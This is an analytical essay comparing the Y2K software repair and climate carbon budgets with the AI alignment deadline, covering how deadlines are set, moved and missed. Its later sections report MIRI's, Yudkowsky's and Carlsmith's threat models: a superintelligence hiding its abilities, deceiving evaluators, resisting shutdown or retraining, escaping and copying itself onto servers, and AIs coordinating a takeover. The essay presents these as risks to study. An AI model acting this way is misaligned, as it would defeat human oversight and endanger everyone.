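# Year 2000 software repair and carbon budgets as precedents for the AI alignment deadline

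## The alignment race and the two problems it is compared with

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Many people who worry about AI describe this work as a race to learn how to align AI before anyone builds a system able to cause a catastrophe. The deadline in this race is the day such a system exists.

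Other technical problems have come with a deadline. In the 1990s programmers repaired software that could not handle the year 2000 (the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K), and they finished most of the work on time. Climate scientists translate a limit on global warming into a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit without passing the limit. Others have converted this budget, which is still shrinking, into "years left". Commentators on AI often cite Y2K but hardly ever the carbon budget, and few of them check whether the cases are alike in relevant ways.

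### The race

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, describes the race by supposing that there is a capability threshold, a level of ability beyond which AI could cause human extinction or something about as bad. Capability research reaches its finish line when someone builds a general AI past the threshold, and alignment research reaches its finish line when someone knows how to align that particular AI. Methods that align weaker models are therefore not enough unless they also work on that AI.

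Gao says that humanity automatically loses if capability gets there before alignment, but mostly takes this as given. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, argues for it in *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk. Engineers get today's AI systems to behave by trial and error, which works only while people survive the errors. MIRI argues that with a system able to wipe out humanity, developers would have to solve many problems on the first try that matters, including some that would never have appeared in weaker systems.

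In Gao's model, alignment must reach the threshold before capability does, but that is not sufficient. Capability keeps growing after the threshold, and if alignment methods do not improve in proportion, they may fail on a later, stronger system, and humanity could still lose. The word "race" is slightly misleading here, because a field that can align the first dangerous system still has to align its successors. The model also implies that only the order of arrival matters at the threshold, so slowing capability helps as much as speeding up alignment.

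Gao sees a worryingly large chance that alignment will be late, but gives three ways it might not be. AI systems that do research might speed up alignment more than capability, because capability progress seems to come largely from adding hardware, while alignment depends more on ideas. Once companies have automated research, they might devote most of it to alignment. Finally, either alignment or an agreement to slow down might turn out to be easy.

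Gao doubts all three. Developers may rely on hardware only because careful engineering is expensive, and automation would make it cheap. Companies that meant to switch to alignment later would probably be spending more on it already. Gao also thinks people very readily underestimate how hard alignment is, and is not much reassured by computer security, one of the few fields that come close to it. These are judgements, and Gao gives no figures for either rate of progress. Gao also concedes that companies may be holding back on alignment only because they think dangerous AI is far away, and is not very confident in the model.

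MIRI holds a starker version. Its threshold is superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, and it treats its arrival as a point of no return that nobody can predict well. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in. They think alignment might take several generations of researchers to catch up with capability. They also doubt that money would close the gap, because few people can tell a sound solution from a bad one, and a crash programme would have trouble finding them. So MIRI wants the world to halt progress towards superintelligence. The doubt about crash programmes matters for any comparison with Y2K, because the world's response to Y2K could fairly be called a crash programme.

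### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s commonly stored a year as two digits, so that 1999 became 99. This shortcut fails when the century changes. In *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), the historian Zachary Loeb gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from the current two-digit year. In 1999 it correctly gets 49, but in 2000 it gets −50. Computers would also rank 00 below 96, as if 2000 came before 1996, as the University of Pittsburgh article *Year 2000* (1996) explained. Some programs hardly used dates and would keep running, others would store the wrong figure and corrupt a database, and others would stop. Loeb stresses that hardly anyone could predict which of these a given system would do, so people had to check the systems.

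Programmers left the century out of dates because memory was expensive. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* estimates that this saved roughly 1 percent of all data space. They kept doing it after the need to save space had passed. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, IBM had in effect made the two-digit year the industry norm by the end of the 1960s. Two American standards, a federal one of 1968 and a national one of 1971, also permitted it. The repair was dull and well understood from the start. Robert Bemer, who helped create the business programming language COBOL, said in a 1997 statement, now among Bemer's papers (archived 2021), that there would have been no problem if programmers had typed "PIC 9999" for the year instead of "PIC 99".

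Bemer also wrote what some count as the first published warning of Y2K, an editorial in the Honeywell Computer Journal called *What's the Date?* (1971). Bemer's annotated bibliography, *Published Papers of Robert W. Bemer* (archived 2019), describes it as the first anywhere in the world, and Loeb also counts it as the first. That seems generous, because the editorial mostly argues for writing dates in the order year, month, day, and it never mentions the year 2000. A note near the end observes that the new national standard let users cut the year to two digits, or even to one, and that "extreme caution should be exercised" when machines process such dates. Bemer's 1979 article, "Time and the Computer", fits the description better, since it states that a program which drops the century digits "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". It also appeared in Interface Age, which had a much wider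 circulation than the Honeywell journal, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*.

Neither article changed much. *Time* reports that Bemer met only derision and retired in 1982, and that the Pentagon promised around 1974 to adopt dates that could handle a new century but then did nothing. Peter de Jager, who later ran an online information centre on the problem, recalls in Columbia Engineering's *Y2K Oral History* that nobody was working on it even in 1989. On 1 January 1990, an IBM office system at his company broke down because it stored the year as a single digit, which Bemer's 1971 note had also warned against. De Jager then set a personal computer to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and switched it off. When he switched it back on ten minutes later, it gave the year as 1984. His 1993 article "Doomsday 2000", in the trade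 magazine *Computerworld*, finally drew people's attention to the problem. By 1997 Bemer was running a Year 2000 repair firm and publicly wondering whether the free market could work to "an inexorable deadline like the Year 2000".

### The carbon budget

Warming rises almost in proportion to the total amount of CO2 people have emitted. Scientists call the ratio the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE, and put it at about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. This ratio can be used to convert a temperature limit into a remaining carbon budget, the amount of CO2 people can still emit before reaching the limit. If CO2 could add another 0.2 °C, the budget would be roughly 440 billion tonnes (0.2 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000). The real calculation also accounts for methane and other influences on temperature. Because nobody knows the TCRE exactly, each budget is given with a probability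 of staying under the limit. A budget with a two-in-three chance is smaller than one with an even chance.

People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so a budget of 440 billion tonnes would last 11 years if emissions stayed level. Public messages about the time left, such as the "12 years" of 2018, rest on budgets and emission pathways of this kind. Unlike the fixed date of 1 January 2000, this deadline depends on how much people emit. If they halved their emissions tomorrow, the budget would last 22 years, and if they reached net zero, where removals balance any remaining CO2 emissions, it would stop shrinking.

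### Who has compared AI with them

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite Y2K. Sceptics describe it as a profitable scare. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real but argues that fear set off a spending frenzy, and that corporations are now profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way. The columnist Peggy Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, written in November 2023, instead asked people to concentrate on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". She disagrees with the sceptics about AI, but her phrase implies that Y2K was not a real danger. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* disputes that view and warns that people may draw the wrong lessons from Y2K.

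The fullest attempt to learn from Y2K as a success is a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* comes from someone with a career in programming tools and software maintenance, and builds on a talk by Martyn Thomas, who led consulting teams on Y2K repairs and became a professor of software engineering. The post argues that humanity failed to coordinate globally on COVID-19 in 2020 but had managed to do so on Y2K in the 1990s, when an International Y2K Cooperation Center recommended sound countermeasures. It says we should want to repeat that success because AI may soon require coordination between countries too.

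The post and the discussion around it then ask why Y2K went so much better than COVID, and the answers are more useful than the headline:

- Specialists could do most of the work, although plenty of ordinary people needed upgrades.
- The problem did not fight back. Once a bank had repaired its systems and sent the consultants home, no new variant of the bug appeared to undo the repair.
- The effort had a definite end.
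- Owners could set a clock forward and see what would happen if they did nothing. One commenter thinks this must have been the decisive factor.
- Organisations could pay once, at some point within about three years, whereas COVID demanded decisions within weeks and then continuous effort.

All of these features explain the contrast with COVID, but AI may not share them. The LessWrong post only expresses a hope that preventing unaligned AI will turn out more like Y2K, and AI appears to lack some of the features. In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, a short blog post, Bryan (2026) points out that nobody knows the date of the AI deadline, that nobody wanted the date bug while millions of people want more powerful AI, and that programmers knew how to repair a date field while no one has an equivalent repair for alignment.

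Loeb, who teaches history at Purdue University and is completing a book on Y2K, focuses instead on what officials learned at the time, which was how much they depended on computers. In Loeb's view, the doomsday headlines of 1999 distract from that lesson, and Y2K can't be used to predict whether AI will end the world. Congressional witnesses in 1996 called Y2K an infrastructure issue that could affect water, power, telephones and banks, and a 1998 presidential directive on critical infrastructure acknowledged that automated and interlinked systems were creating new vulnerabilities. Loeb sees banks, telecommunications companies and the oil and gas industry now building AI into their operations for efficiency and cost, the same reasons that once favoured two-digit years, so even people who refuse to use AI may end up relying on it.

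Unlike the other comparisons, Loeb's likens AI to the computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which people were installing without much thought for the consequences, and not to the bug of 1999. The danger Loeb describes doesn't depend on a capability threshold, and nobody could announce a deadline for it. The essay therefore neither supports the race framing nor counts against it, except as a reminder that a society can create problems for itself long before the date that everyone is watching.

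Comparisons between AI timelines and climate deadlines are much rarer. David Strom's sceptical opinion column *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026) groups the three together as alarms of one type. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues more carefully, in passing, that countries dealt with acid rain and ozone depletion much as they dealt with Y2K, by having companies make a one-time investment over several years. With greenhouse gases, the commenter says, one-time investments such as solar plants are happening, but indefinite commitments, such as removing as much CO2 as people emit, are not. The comment is about whether the effort is one-time or indefinite, and it doesn't discuss the countdown. Nobody seems to have examined at length what a carbon budget, as a way of setting and announcing a deadline, has in common with a forecast of dangerous AI.

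### How to test a precedent

A precedent can mislead even well-informed people. In 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey of a flu that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic, and the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, discuss the case in *Thinking in Time* (1986) and recommend listing a precedent's likenesses to the present case, then its differences, before relying on it. In 1976 the differences would have included that doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu, which they had lacked in 1918, and that the new strain was not spreading beyond the base.

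Listing similarities and differences does not settle much by itself, because any two events share countless features and differ in countless others. Y2K and AI both involve computers and both inspired doomsday headlines, but nothing follows from either similarity. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha gives a way to tell which similarities and differences matter. Someone who argues from an analogy must first state how certain features of the known case are connected to its outcome. They must then show that the same connection could hold in the new case, which means that no feature essential to it is missing there. However striking a difference looks, it matters only if it breaks this connection, in which case the lesson fails no matter how many similarities there are.

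The fixed date, the feature of Y2K that people mention first, cannot by itself explain why programmers finished on time. Everyone had known when the year 2000 would arrive, and Bemer had spelled out the danger in 1979, yet ten years later de Jager could find nobody working on it. Something else must have changed in the 1990s, and anyone who wants to repeat the success with AI needs to know what it was. The clock test is a stronger candidate, because an owner who watches a system fail has a reason to pay for its repair. We therefore need to find out whether AI developers have any test that shows an owner the future failure as plainly.

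The carbon budget has to be treated slightly differently because there is no finished success to explain. It is more useful as a precedent for particular difficulties, such as a deadline that shifts with people's behaviour or a burden that never ends.

MIRI counts overreliance on analogies among the common errors people make about AI. It says people are familiar with unintelligent machines and intelligent humans, so they treat AI as one or the other when they should consider it on its own terms. Listing the differences between alignment and the two precedents answers only part of this objection, because a list that starts from the precedents tends to omit whatever they lack. For example, MIRI expects advanced AI to become good at deceiving the people who evaluate it. Faulty date fields and CO2 don't deceive anyone, so someone who knew only those two cases might never think to ask whether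 AI would.

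## Finding what sets the date and what happens when it passes

Someone who says a problem has a deadline is making two independent claims, one about when something will happen and one about the consequences of being late. A tax return is due on a known date, and filing it late brings a modest fine. A patient waiting for a heart transplant doesn't know how long they have, and will die if the heart comes too late. A lesson from Y2K or the carbon budget may therefore not apply to AI, either because the date works differently or because the consequences of missing it are different.

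### A date on the calendar

A fixed deadline falls on the same date whatever people do. For example, *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) calls the Y2K deadline of 31 December 1999 immovable. Most companies aimed to finish a year early, by December 1998, for safety.

Many systems failed well before 1 January 2000. A program that uses two-digit years can go wrong as soon as it handles a date in 2000, and programs that deal with expiry dates, contracts or forecasts handle such dates years in advance. Each system therefore had its own deadline, which was earlier than 1 January 2000 by roughly as far ahead as its dates ran. A Computerworld article from about 1998 calls this date the "failure horizon".

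| System | How far it looked ahead | When it failed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate's insurance policies and loans | ten years or more | from 1990 | Computerworld |
| An insurer's renewal notices | four years | about 1996 | Thomas |
| Amway's forecasting system | five years | mid-1996 | Computerworld |
| Machines reading cards issued in 1997 | three years | 1997 | Thomas |
| Racal's card terminals in British shops | four working days | late December 1999 | Thomas |

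The renewal notices, for example, offered customers cover from 1996 to 1900.

Other systems failed early because programmers had given the number 99 a special meaning. A record with the year 99 sorts to the end of a file, so some programs treated it as a sign that there were no more records. Thomas explains that these programs would go wrong in 1999 at the latest. IBM systems used 99/365, the last day of 1999, to mark files that owners wanted to keep permanently, and a guide for executives on InformIT warned that all those files would expire on that day.

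Y2K failures were already common by September 1999. ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999) reported a survey by the consultancy Cap Gemini America in which 75 percent of the largest US companies had already had one, up from 55 percent the previous winter. Most involved wrong financial figures or interrupted processing, and very few disrupted the business. According to Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999), the research firm Gartner forecast that about a quarter of all Y2K failures would happen before 1 January 2000 and only 8 percent within two weeks of it, so it didn't expect most systems to fail at midnight.

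The early failures were useful warnings. At Amway, a mixing system rejected a batch of chemicals because it read an expiry date of 2000 as 1900. The company's Year 2000 coordinator told Computerworld that senior managers had thought 2000 was a long way off until they learned that things were already breaking. Even the more serious failures were survivable. A system at the agency that supplies the US military dropped 90,000 items from its inventory, and staff needed 400 hours to fix the error. The early failures also had the same cause as the later ones, so a company that understood why its card reader rejected an expiry date in 1997 knew what would go wrong in 2000.

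The year 2000 was a fixed date, but some system owners could delay its effects. About 10 percent of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999, so Visa asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards. It lifted the ban in October 1997, when most of the faulty machines had been replaced or repaired. This worked only because banks choose the expiry dates on their cards, and it could not have lasted long. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI, received a temporary fix for the two-digit fault in his mail system, but the fix failed on 1 January 2001.

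Owners without such a trick could only start earlier, work faster or repair less. Supervalu, an American food wholesaler, made the most of its time by repairing its critical applications in the order in which they would first fail. One advantage of a fixed date was that nobody could lobby for an extension.

### A date that depends on emissions

A moving deadline, such as the carbon budget's, comes earlier or later depending on what people do. Cutting emissions slows the countdown, and reaching net zero stops it. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, add that removing CO2 from the air would reverse it. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that, for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, a little more than three years remained at the start of 2026.

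Cutting emissions delays the date when the carbon budget runs out, whereas correcting date fields did not delay the year 2000. A country that closes a coal plant does part of the repair and also leaves more time for the rest.

The drawback is that people can also move such a deadline on paper. Asayama and colleagues worry that a tight deadline will encourage policymakers to extend it when they should be meeting it. They cite psychological research which found that people who are short of something, including time, tend to borrow too much of it without weighing the cost. They describe two ways of borrowing time:

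- Governments can accept overshoot, which means passing a temperature limit and later returning below it by removing CO2. If the budget counts emissions up to the moment when the temperature comes back to the limit, and not up to the moment when it first crosses it, the deadline moves back a long way and nobody has to admit failure.
- Governments can use solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight while the CO2 stays in the air. They then have to remove the CO2 later on a large scale, or keep up the cooling indefinitely.

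Seven years later, the first of these has partly come true. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that the world had lost the chance to hold warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. In the statement, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP measures governments against a new pathway in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. The benchmark did shift, but UNEP admitted the failure openly, and the new pathway is still demanding. It requires emissions to fall 45 percent from their 2025 level by 2035, whereas countries' latest pledges would cut them by 11–15 percent.

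### A date that depends on developers

The AI deadline also moves. It arrives when someone builds a system past the capability threshold, so it depends on how much developers invest and what they choose to build. A worldwide halt, or an agreed limit on capability, would stop the AI countdown much as net zero would stop the carbon one. In most other respects, delaying the deadline is harder for AI than for carbon.

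One reason is that there is no agreed measure of how far today's AI is from the threshold, whereas scientists publish the carbon budget every year with a range of uncertainty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people won't necessarily know even when they have reached the threshold. His *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) is the fullest attempt to work out what reaching it would mean. MIRI concludes that waiting to see how AI develops is probably not survivable. It wants governments to build an "off switch" in advance by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites.

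Another difference is that every country's emissions count toward the carbon budget, while the AI date depends on whichever developer gets there first. If one country halves its emissions, the world uses up the budget more slowly, in proportion to that country's share. If one AI developer stops, the date moves only if that developer was in the lead or others stop too. MIRI likewise says that a cautious project can halt voluntarily without stopping an incautious one.

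Alignment research also does not delay the threshold, whereas cutting emissions makes the carbon budget last longer. Slowing capability development is a separate decision with its own drawbacks, and it helps only if researchers can use the extra time. They could make less use of that time if they turned out to need more capable systems to study.

Finally, the AI countdown may speed up by itself. MIRI expects AI to do more and more of the research that improves AI, and thinks this could rapidly spiral out of control. The carbon budget has feedbacks too, such as CO2 from thawing permafrost, but Forster and colleagues subtract only about 7 billion tonnes for the feedbacks not counted elsewhere in their calculation. There is also no obvious way to reverse the AI countdown, since it would be hard to unlearn a method or recall every copy of a published model.

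Carlsmith suggests raising the threshold, an option with no close parallel in the other two cases. Carlsmith ties the danger to an AI having a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Whether an AI has this advantage depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI. If people kept power widely distributed and continually improved their defences, an AI that could take over today's world might not be able to take over a better-prepared one. Carlsmith thinks this could prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over, but is much less hopeful about groups of AIs.

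### What happens when the carbon budget runs out

Nothing in particular will happen on the day the carbon budget runs out. Forster and colleagues don't even expect warming to reach 1.5 °C at exactly that time, because methane and other pollutants also affect the temperature and past CO2 emissions may have some delayed effect. At the current rate, they expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

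The effects of crossing 1.5 °C will also be gradual. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told PBS that the limit is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided still means less damage. UNEP says that each additional year above the limit adds to the risk. Missing this deadline by a little is therefore only a little worse than meeting it, and leaves just as much reason to keep cutting emissions.

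People can also partly undo the effect of exceeding a carbon budget by removing CO2, which lowers the temperature at roughly the same rate as emitting it raises it. According to IIASA, a research institute in Austria, UNEP estimated in 2025 that reversing each 0.1 °C of overshoot would require removing and permanently storing about five years' worth of current global CO2 emissions.

Larger overshoots are harder to reverse, partly because they leave more CO2 to remove. Forster and colleagues think that removing CO2 probably cools as much as emitting it warms when the overshoot is small, but some models suggest that this holds less well for larger overshoots. According to Argus Media, a separate UNEP report on overshoot found that even an optimistic expansion of removal would probably lower temperatures by no more than a few tenths of a degree this century. The world could then get back below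 1.5 °C by 2100 only if warming peaked well below 2 °C. Current policies lead to 2.7 °C in 2100, which is why Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) warns of an "irrecoverable overshoot".

Lowering the temperature would not repair all the damage, either. Sea levels will keep rising for centuries in response to past warming, and UNEP lists ice sheets, ocean circulation and coral among the systems that more warming could change irreversibly. So harm that builds up gradually can still be permanent. By contrast, a Y2K bug could make a program fail in an instant, but its owner could usually correct it afterwards. Anyone who argues that AI failures would be gradual must therefore show separately that people could correct them.

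### Whether people could recover from an AI failure

MIRI argues that an AI catastrophe would be sudden and irreversible. It expects a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals to hide its abilities and intentions, because people might stop it if they knew. The AI would make itself undetectable or indispensable until it was sure to win. It could then act very quickly. MIRI compares it, at minimum, to a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, so that each does almost two hundred years of thinking a week. If the AI used self-replicating machines or engineered organisms, they could go from unnoticeable to ubiquitous in surprisingly few doublings. Nobody could try again after extinction. Even before that, the AI would resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals, because either would stop it from achieving its current goals.

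The fullest recent statement of the irreversibility half comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that people will get only one real attempt at aligning superintelligence, even if the catastrophe is slow. It relies on three historical cases:

- NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates. The engineers had planned for errors, but this error destroyed their means of correcting errors.
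- NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked slowly into its feed lines for 11 months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had experience of earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced those 11 months.
- France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to stop a German invasion, and expected an army to need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest. In 1940 the Germans got through too fast for France to respond. They invaded one battalion after another, but this gave France no time to learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences.

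Yudkowsky argues that researchers can experiment only on weaker AI systems, which would not kill everyone if something went wrong, and must then apply what they learn to a system that could. The difference matters because an AI that reasons well will know whether it is strong enough to win. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. They may return the ten dollars because they are honest, or because it is not worth stealing.

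If Yudkowsky is right, AI will not have early failures as useful as those of Y2K. Amway could learn from its mixing system because it misread the year 2000 in the same way other systems would later, and no program deliberately hid its faults before 2000. We may learn much less about a strong AI from a weak one that behaves well.

Carlsmith's best reply is that having only one attempt does not make failure likely. People never get to learn from an extinction, whatever causes it. A small experiment near a supervolcano also allows only one attempt at not triggering an eruption that wipes out humanity, but we don't worry about it because it almost certainly won't trigger one. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by practising in similar enough but less dangerous situations. They might also catch a weaker AI trying to take over and learn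 from that. On this view, success depends on how much of what people learn from safe failures still holds in the dangerous case.

Yudkowsky answers that the gap is far larger for AI than it was for the Mars Observer. NASA's engineers understood the conditions in space very well and still lost the probe, whereas AI developers poorly understand what goes on inside even today's systems. He also accepts that serious engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, but says they do so by choosing projects that already ought to work for well-understood reasons. This is a strong reply to anyone who cites the Moon landing. But it doesn't settle how much transfers from weak AI to strong AI, and one commenter objects that the essay's arguments can't. The essay makes a good case that the worst failures would be final, but a few analogies with space probes and forts can't establish whether those failures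 are likely.

The best argument for expecting gradual, correctable failure assumes that no AI, and no group of AIs acting together, is strong enough to take over at once. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from a company and copying itself onto servers in one country, and another doing the same elsewhere, with no contact between them. If enough AIs escaped and people failed to contain them, humans could end up powerless. But if the escapes were six months apart, people could deal with the first and regain full control before the second began. Each escape would be a serious incident that people could learn from, and a takeover would require people to fail repeatedly.

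Yudkowsky replies to this with the example of the Maginot Line. People can correct a process that unfolds in steps only if they can respond faster than it advances, and in 1940 the French could not. The example of Viking 1 suggests that a failure may also disable the means of correcting it. People would probably rely on some AI systems to catch failures in others, and the systems doing the checking might fail too.

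Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. Defending against a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, so more and more of the world's power would pass through AI systems. If these systems could coordinate, they might take over together, and Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably be able to do so eventually if development continues without slowing. Even without coordination, a war or one AI's visible bid for power could give many others a reason to act at the same time, and the six months between incidents might shrink to days.

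An AI failure could also fall between these two cases, developing slowly but still being impossible for people to reverse. MIRI expects shutting AI down to become more costly and difficult as the economy grows more dependent on it. People might then see the harm growing and be unable to stop it, which would resemble rising sea levels more than a failed computer or a sudden attack. So the speed of an AI failure matters less by itself than whether people would notice the failure and still be able to correct it.

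### What one year's delay would cost

To see how much the type of deadline matters, suppose that in each case the people doing the repair start a year late.

A company with three years of Y2K work that starts in January 1996 will finish in December 1998, a year before the deadline. If it starts a year later, the deadline doesn't move, so the company loses that year of margin. It will finish in December 1999 with no time to spare for problems, and any system that handles dates a year ahead will already have failed unless the company repaired it early.

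In practice the cost was often smaller. Thomas says that Y2K repairs cost one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 and that the price eventually fell to a few pennies because automated tools became very good at them. Companies that started late could buy these tools and catch up, and Young reports in *Reflection on Y2K* that they usually beat the deadline. But Thomas adds that many companies chose to replace their systems, ran out of time and cut testing short, which led to failures later.

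Forster and colleagues give a carbon budget of 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. If emissions had fallen in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year at the beginning of 2026 to net zero, they would have averaged 21 billion tonnes a year. The budget would then have lasted 130 ÷ 21 = 6.2 years, so the world would have had to reach net zero in early 2032.

If emissions instead stay level for one year before they start to fall, the budget shrinks to 88 billion tonnes, which allows 88 ÷ 21 = 4.2 years for the decline. The world must then reach net zero in early 2031, a year earlier than if the cuts had started immediately, and it has two years less to make them.

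Both schedules are far faster than anything governments are planning. In a more realistic case, the world starts a year late and still takes the full 6.2 years. It then emits an extra 42 billion tonnes, which at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.02 °C. This fits what Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, told PBS: every five years of delay adds at least a tenth of a degree to peak warming. To undo the extra warming, people would later have to remove about a year's worth of today's emissions. A year's delay therefore makes the deadline much harder to meet, but missing it by that much does only a little more harm.

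Nobody knows when the first dangerous AI will be built. Suppose researchers would have learned to align it in ten years but will now take eleven. The delay changes the outcome only if someone builds it during the eleventh year. If there is a 10 percent chance of that, the delay adds 10 percentage points to the chance that dangerous AI arrives before researchers can align it. In MIRI's view, this is a 10-point increase in the chance of extinction. If failures are gradual and correctable, it is a 10-point increase in the chance of a year or so of dangerous incidents to contain.

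This assumes that the threshold stays where it was. If developers also slow capability work, so that the threshold arrives a year later, the margin stays the same. If they use the year to move researchers and computers from alignment to capability, the threshold comes closer and the margin shrinks by more than a year, as it does with carbon. The Y2K manager could at least count the months remaining and see how much of the margin was gone. An AI developer who loses a year can't tell at the time whether the margin is unchanged or too little time remains to finish alignment before the threshold.

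## Calculating how much time is left

The time left before a moving deadline depends on how far away the limit is and how fast people are approaching it. Climate scientists publish estimates of both every year, along with the uncertainty, which is much larger than a phrase like "three years left" suggests. AI forecasters don't yet agree on what to measure.

### The arithmetic of the carbon budget

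For their June 2026 estimate, Forster and colleagues worked out how much more warming CO2 can cause before the world reaches 1.5 °C, and then converted that warming into tonnes:

1. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 °C over the years 2016–2025, compared with 1850–1900. That leaves 0.26 °C.
2. Changes in other pollutants will probably add 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C for CO2.
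3. At a TCRE of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, it takes about 360 billion tonnes of CO2 to cause that much warming (0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000).
4. The 1.24 °C is a ten-year average, so it describes the middle of the decade, the start of 2021. Between then and the end of 2025 people emitted 213 billion tonnes. Subtracting these, and the 7 billion for feedbacks, removes about 220 billion tonnes.

The result is about 140 billion tonnes, but the published figure is 130. The difference presumably comes from rounding, because each hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 billion tonnes and the inputs above are only accurate to the nearest hundredth. At 42 billion tonnes a year, 130 billion tonnes last 3.1 years from the start of 2026, until early 2029.

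The second step assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world will cut methane by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about 80 percent. Sulphur dioxide forms particles that cool the planet, so cutting it removes some of that cooling. If methane and nitrous oxide don't fall as assumed, the CO2 budget is smaller. Depending on how well the world controls these other pollutants, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller. A failure to cut methane could therefore reduce the 130 billion tonnes to zero.

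### Why the answer ranges from three months to eleven years

The figure of 130 billion tonnes gives an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues also calculate budgets for other probabilities and limits. Dividing them by 42 billion tonnes a year gives the time left from the start of 2026:

| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5 °C (billion tonnes) | Time left | Budget for 2 °C (billion tonnes) | Time left |
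|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 11 years | 2,300 | 55 years |
| 17% | 340 | 8 years | 1,800 | 43 years |
| 33% | 210 | 5 years | 1,310 | 31 years |
| 50% | 130 | 3 years | 1,050 | 25 years |
| 67% | 80 | 2 years | 860 | 20 years |
| 83% | 30 | 9 months | 690 | 16 years |
| 90% | 10 | 3 months | 600 | 14 years |

The carbon budget for a 90% chance of staying below 1.5 °C ran out in about March 2026, while the budget for a 10% chance lasts until 2037. Both dates are based on the same science and emissions, and differ only in how much risk is accepted.

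The largest budget for 1.5 °C is 48 times the smallest, although the table allows only for uncertainty in the TCRE, which varies by a factor of three. Working backwards from the table gives a TCRE of about 0.23 to about 0.7 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. At the low value, 0.16 °C of warming takes about 700 billion tonnes, and at the high value it takes about 230 billion. Subtracting the same 220 billion tonnes from each leaves budgets of 480 billion and 10 billion tonnes.

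For 2 °C, which is further away, the same uncertainty produces budgets that differ by less than a factor of four. The proportional uncertainty therefore grows as warming approaches the limit, and the countdown is least precise when people most want to rely on it. Y2K managers did not have this problem because their deadline was a known date.

The full uncertainty is larger still. When Forster and colleagues include possible delayed warming from past CO2, the uncertain effects of other pollutants, and feedbacks that models represent poorly, some budgets for a high probability of staying below a low warming limit become negative. A negative budget means the world would pass the limit even if CO2 emissions stopped today, and would have to remove CO2 to get back below it.

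### A countdown that stood still

A year earlier, the same annual series had estimated a budget of 130 billion tonnes from the beginning of 2025. *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* reported that this too would last a little more than three years. People then emitted about 42 billion tonnes, but the new estimate was again 130 billion.

According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the estimate of human-caused warming rose less than scientists had expected, which largely offset the year's emissions in the budget. A year of emissions causes about 0.02 °C of warming, so lowering the estimate of past warming by that much adds a year back to the remaining budget. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37 °C, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, so revisions of 0.02 °C are bound to happen.

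Over a longer period, the revisions have gone the other way. Forster and colleagues say that the budget has shrunk by about 370 billion tonnes since the last major assessment by the UN's climate panel, which counted from 2020. That implies a budget of about 500 billion tonnes in 2020, enough to last until the end of 2031 at 42 billion tonnes a year. The budget is now expected to run out in early 2029.

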